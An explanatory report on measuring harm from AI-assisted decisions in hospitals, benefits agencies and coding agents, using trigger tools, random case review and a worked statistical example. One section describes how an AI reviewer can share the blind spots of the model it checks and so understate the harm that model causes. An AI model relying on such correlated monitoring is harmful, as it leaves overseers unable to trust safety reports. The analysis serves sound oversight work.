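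Some obvious triggers may work badly, such as flagging notes that doctors edited heavily. The University of California, Davis, pilot of an AI scribe suggests that editing depends more on the doctor than on the quality of the draft. Taylor and colleagues found that ear, nose and throat specialists typically changed 34% of the words, compared with 8% for family doctors. Yet the specialists found no errors that carried any risk in the 26 drafts they rated. The sample is small, with only three specialists, but it shows why a hospital should test each trigger before relying on it.

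Like voluntary reports, triggers based on corrections miss mistakes that nobody notices. The list therefore also needs triggers that depend only on later events, such as an unexpected admission.

### A quick screen, then an expert

Most cases that a trigger flags will involve no harm, so a quick human check can save experts a lot of time. *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* describes such a check at five US children's emergency departments. Software flagged 2,937 visits because the child had returned within ten days and needed admission, had needed more intensive care within 24 hours, or had died within 24 hours. Clinicians looked briefly at each record and set aside 95% as unlikely to involve a missed diagnosis. They reviewed the other 151 in detail and found 76 missed opportunities for diagnosis, more than half of which had harmed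 the child.

The quick check can also discard real cases. If clinicians were wrong about 2% of the 2,786 records they discarded, they missed 56 cases, and the true total was 132 instead of 76. A trigger tool for AI-assisted decisions should therefore also send a random sample of the discarded records to the experts.

Two experts should judge each remaining case separately, since hospital reviewers often disagree. They should first decide whether anyone was harmed, and how badly, without seeing what the AI produced. Seeing its answer first could lead them to accept its reasoning, or to blame it for an injury that the disease caused. Only then should they open the log and judge whether the AI contributed. A plain yes or no would hide important differences, so they could choose between four descriptions:

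- The AI gave bad advice, and the person followed it.
- The AI left out something important, and the person didn't notice.
- The AI gave good advice, but the person missed or rejected it.
- The AI had nothing to do with the harm.

The first three all occurred at Penda's clinics, though not always with an injury. Each needs a different remedy. For example, better advice would not help an infant whose clinician may never have seen the alert, and a more prominent alert would make bad advice more dangerous.

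### A worked example

Suppose a health system makes 100,000 AI-assisted decisions in a year, and staff file 40 voluntary reports of harm from them. Reviewers draw a random sample of 2,000 decisions, and software finds a trigger in 300 of them. In this simplified example, experts review all 300 in full and find 60 harms.

The experts also review a random sample of 170 of the 1,700 decisions without a trigger and find 2 harms. Because they review one in ten of these decisions, the 2 harms represent about 20 among all 1,700.

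| | Trigger | No trigger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the sample | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Decisions that experts review | 300 | 170 | 470 |
| Harms they find | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Estimated harms in the sample | 60 | 20 | 80 |

These numbers give the main results:

harm rate = 80 / 2,000 = 4%, or about 4,000 of the 100,000 decisions

sensitivity of the triggers = 60 / 80 = 75%

capture by voluntary reports = 40 / 4,000 = 1%

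Without the 170 extra reviews, the health system would have reported a harm rate of 3% without knowing what share of the harm its triggers missed. The capture figure depends on the assumption that each report describes a separate, real harm, and it comes from comparing two totals, not from matching reports to cases. Matching would need a much larger sample, because at a capture rate of 1%, staff would probably have reported at most one of the 62 harms the experts found.

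### How much depends on two cases

The estimate changes considerably if the experts happen to find one harm more or less among the 170 decisions.

| Harms found among the 170 | Estimated harm rate | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 75% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 67% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 60% |

The 95% confidence interval for 2 harms in 170 decisions runs from about 0.14% to 4.2%. The 1,700 decisions without a trigger could therefore contain from 2 to about 71 harms, and the triggers' sensitivity could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. Chance also affects the count of 60 harms among the flagged decisions, but much less. With both sources of uncertainty included, the total for the year is between about 2,900 and 6,700 harms, of which voluntary reports captured between 0.6% and 1.4%. The health system can be confident that staff reported very little of the harm,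 but not that its triggers work well.

The two harms could also be mistakes by the experts. If they wrongly see harm in 1 of every 100 harmless cases, they will find about two harms among 170 decisions even if there are none. A second pair of experts should therefore check every harm the first pair finds in a case without a trigger.

Reviewing more of these cases is the most direct solution. If the experts read 850 of the 1,700 and found 10 harms, the estimates would still be 4% and 75%, but the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between 62% and 86%. That would take 680 more reviews.

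In *Development and Validation of a Trigger Tool*, Hwang, Ah and colleagues (2021) tested 28 triggers for drug-related harm on 66,564 emergency visits at four Korean hospitals. The triggers flagged about a third of the visits. A pharmacist and a physician at each hospital then reviewed a random quarter of both the flagged and the unflagged visits, 16,641 in all.

They found 745 drug-related injuries among the flagged visits and 214 among the others, so the sensitivity was 77.7%, close to the invented figure of 75%. The confidence interval is narrower, from about 75% to 80%, because the triggers missed 214 injuries instead of two. The triggers found 86% of the serious injuries, so the injuries they missed were milder on average. Only 14% of the flagged visits involved an injury.

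Finding only a few missed cases is less of a problem if reviewers read every unflagged record. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, reviewers read all 164 records without a trigger and found four injuries, compared with 138 in the records with a trigger. The sensitivity was therefore 97% (interval about 93% to 99%). Each missed injury counted once, rather than ten times as in the worked example.

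### Harm that people would have caused anyway

The 4% harm rate in the worked example includes every harm that followed an AI-assisted decision, whatever its cause. Suppose experts judge that the AI contributed to a quarter of these harms, or 1% of decisions. Suppose also that the second sample, without AI, has a harm rate of 5%. If the two groups are alike and the experts are right, the AI contributed to about 1,000 harms in the year but prevented about 2,000 others. A health system that counted only the harms the AI contributed to might switch off a tool that reduced harm overall.

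If the second sample instead shows a harm rate of 3% without AI, the tool may be adding 1,000 harms a year, even if experts can't identify its role in each one.

Small differences in harm rates are hard to measure. To tell a rate of 4% from one of 3% reliably, reviewers would need about 5,300 decisions in each group, even if they found every harm. With 2,000 in each, the margin of error on the difference is more than a percentage point, and it roughly doubles if they read only a tenth of the unflagged cases. In a small sample, the expert judgments can still help a team decide what to fix, but they can't show whether the tool does more good than harm.

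### A clinical note, a benefits decision and a coding agent

In the earlier example, the AI scribe left a woman's blood thinner out of her visit note. Three weeks later a second doctor read the note and prescribed ibuprofen, and five days after that she was admitted to hospital with a bleeding stomach. Reviewers would miss her if the trigger were an admission within ten days of the sampled visit, because she was admitted 26 days after the visit the scribe recorded. They would need a longer window, or a trigger that compares the medicines in each note with pharmacy records. Once they found her, they could play the recording, hear her mention the drug, and see that it is missing from both the draft and the signed note. They would then record a serious harm to which the AI contributed by omitting the drug.

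Doctors can also check their own notes quickly. At the University of California, Davis, they typically needed 38 seconds to fill in the form for each draft, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes clinicians at another medical group auditing a random selection of their own notes. These checks can count errors, but they can't show which ones later hurt someone.

For a benefits decision, the agency would keep the wage data, the rule the program applied, the letter it sent, and any change an employee made. Experts would judge whether the evidence supported the decision and what harm it caused the person, such as lost money or weeks without income. Triggers could include a successful appeal, a refund, or a new claim soon after a refusal.

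Michigan's experience shows why an agency also has to review cases without a trigger. The state later overturned 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. If reviewers had read a random 170 of those cases, they would have found about 119 of the overturned findings. That would have been enough to stop the program, even though a sample of 170 leaves a lot of uncertainty when it contains only two harms.

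A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before adding it to the program. Pull requests are a convenient unit to sample because platforms such as GitHub store them with their later history. Researchers have already collected agents' pull requests from thousands of projects.

Comparison with human work is especially important for code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) sets out to compare, under the same conditions, how often agents' and people's pull requests need a follow-up fix. It cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which people changed agents' code less often than human code, but the changes to agents' code were more often corrections. A team that counted only changes would conclude that the agents did better work, although the share of corrections might suggest the opposite.

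The triggers also need human judgment. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that a team may undo a change because it is redesigning the program, not because the change was faulty. Researchers read 717 pull requests by agents for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) and concluded that acceptance or rejection alone isn't enough to judge an agent's performance. Experts would still have to find out whether a faulty change harmed anyone, for example by exposing customers' data or taking a hospital's system offline, which most bugs don't do.

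### Harm that leaves no trace

The most serious objection to the design is that it can only find harm that appears in the records. A patient may go to a different hospital, and a person who loses benefits may give up without appealing. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often don't know AI was involved in their care, so they are unlikely to mention it when they complain. Some harm also leaves no distinctive clue. The Korean triggers could not detect falls or confusion caused by drugs, because no particular test, treatment or diagnosis code pointed to them.

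Reviewers could find some of this harm by contacting people, as researchers did in Penda's 2025 trial. A health system could phone a few hundred people from its random sample and compare their answers with the records to estimate how much harm the records leave out.

Scripted tests, like the simulated visits in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, may be the only practical way to detect errors that even the people involved can't notice. The interpreter made nine omissions in those visits, and one scribe repeated six of them while the other repeated seven. A hospital could run such tests after every software update. The tests measure how the AI handles known errors, but not how often those errors happen to real patients, so they can't replace the random sample.

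### When the reviewer is also an AI

Language models could do much of the reading, but *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* argues that on their own they are unlikely to identify rare safety events correctly. When the decision under review also involved AI, the reviewing model may make the same mistake as the model it is checking, particularly if both come from the same company or were trained on similar data. For example, a reviewing model that classifies a dangerous dose as normal will not flag another model's recommendation of that dose.

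This could make AI look safer than it is. Suppose the true harm rate is 4% with and without AI, and the AI's mistakes cause half of the harms in the AI group. Suppose also that the reviewing model finds 90% of the harms that people caused but only 50% of those that the AI caused. The measured rate would be 3.6% without AI and 2.8% with it, and the health system would conclude that AI reduced harm by more than a fifth when it made no difference.

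Using a different company's model might help, but its mistakes may not be independent. It is safer for people to review a random sample of the cases the model cleared, in both groups. They should have access to the original evidence, such as a recording.

### Privacy and cost

A complete log would contain sensitive information about patients and staff. Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to the medical record instead of copies, limiting who can open the log, and removing names before hospitals pool their data. They would also let hospitals keep full details for only some cases, such as a random sample or those that a risk rule flags.

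If a hospital keeps full details only for risky cases, reviewers can't examine the others later, so they couldn't do the 170 reviews in the worked example. A random sample avoids this problem and protects privacy better than keeping everything. The health system could randomly select 2,000 of its 100,000 decisions as they happen, keep full details for those, and store only basic information about the rest. It would then have little evidence about a serious injury outside the sample, so it might also want to keep details of every case for a limited time.

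Staff may worry that managers will use the logs against them, just as some fear that incident reports will lead to punishment. The researchers who phone clinicians about canceled orders try to avoid raising this fear by asking open questions about what happened instead of asking them to admit a mistake.

The reviews would not be very expensive for a large organization. The Global Trigger Tool takes 39 minutes of staff time per record. At that rate, reviewing 470 cases would take about 305 hours, and reviewing an equal sample of cases without AI would double that. Reading 850 unflagged cases in each group instead of 170 would bring the total to about 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person. These figures leave out the cost of building the logs and linking them to outcomes, which may be larger. Small hospitals could share the review work by using the same triggers and pooling their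 samples.

### What health systems are planning

The Duke white paper, published in March 2026, covers many of the organizational arrangements a trigger tool would need. Joyce and colleagues recommend that each AI tool have named owners, a monitoring plan and a shutdown procedure, and that vendors tell hospitals about updates that could affect safety. Besides the AI flag on its incident reports, Duke Health has a dashboard that counts safety events by severity, tool and location, with the counts adjusted to make comparison easier.

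But the white paper does not propose reviewing a random sample of cases, so Duke's counts still depend on staff noticing a problem and connecting it with AI. In the worked example, a dashboard based on reports would show 0.4 harms per 1,000 decisions, while the case review would show about 40.

The framework that Sebin and Karaman Sebin published in September 2026 goes further toward measuring harm. It follows an AI error through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, a faulty output, the user's response, the resulting decision, and the harm. For each stage, it suggests what to measure, who is responsible, and what to do if the results are bad. For example, a hospital would track how often users agree with wrong advice and restrict the tool if this happened too often. It would also count harms and near misses per use, and incident reports would name the product and its version.

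A hospital has to review cases to judge which advice was wrong before it can calculate how often users accept wrong advice. The framework doesn't specify how to choose those cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin state that nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, and that there is little evidence this kind of governance reduces harm. They cite a review that found 77 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare organizations, many of them hard to apply.

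They let each hospital set its own limits on acceptable harm, which is sensible because a tool for intensive care carries different risks from one that writes letters. But a limit is useful only if the hospital can tell when a tool exceeds it. If the health system in the worked example had set its limit at 5%, its estimate of 4% would look acceptable, but the true rate could be as high as 6.7%.
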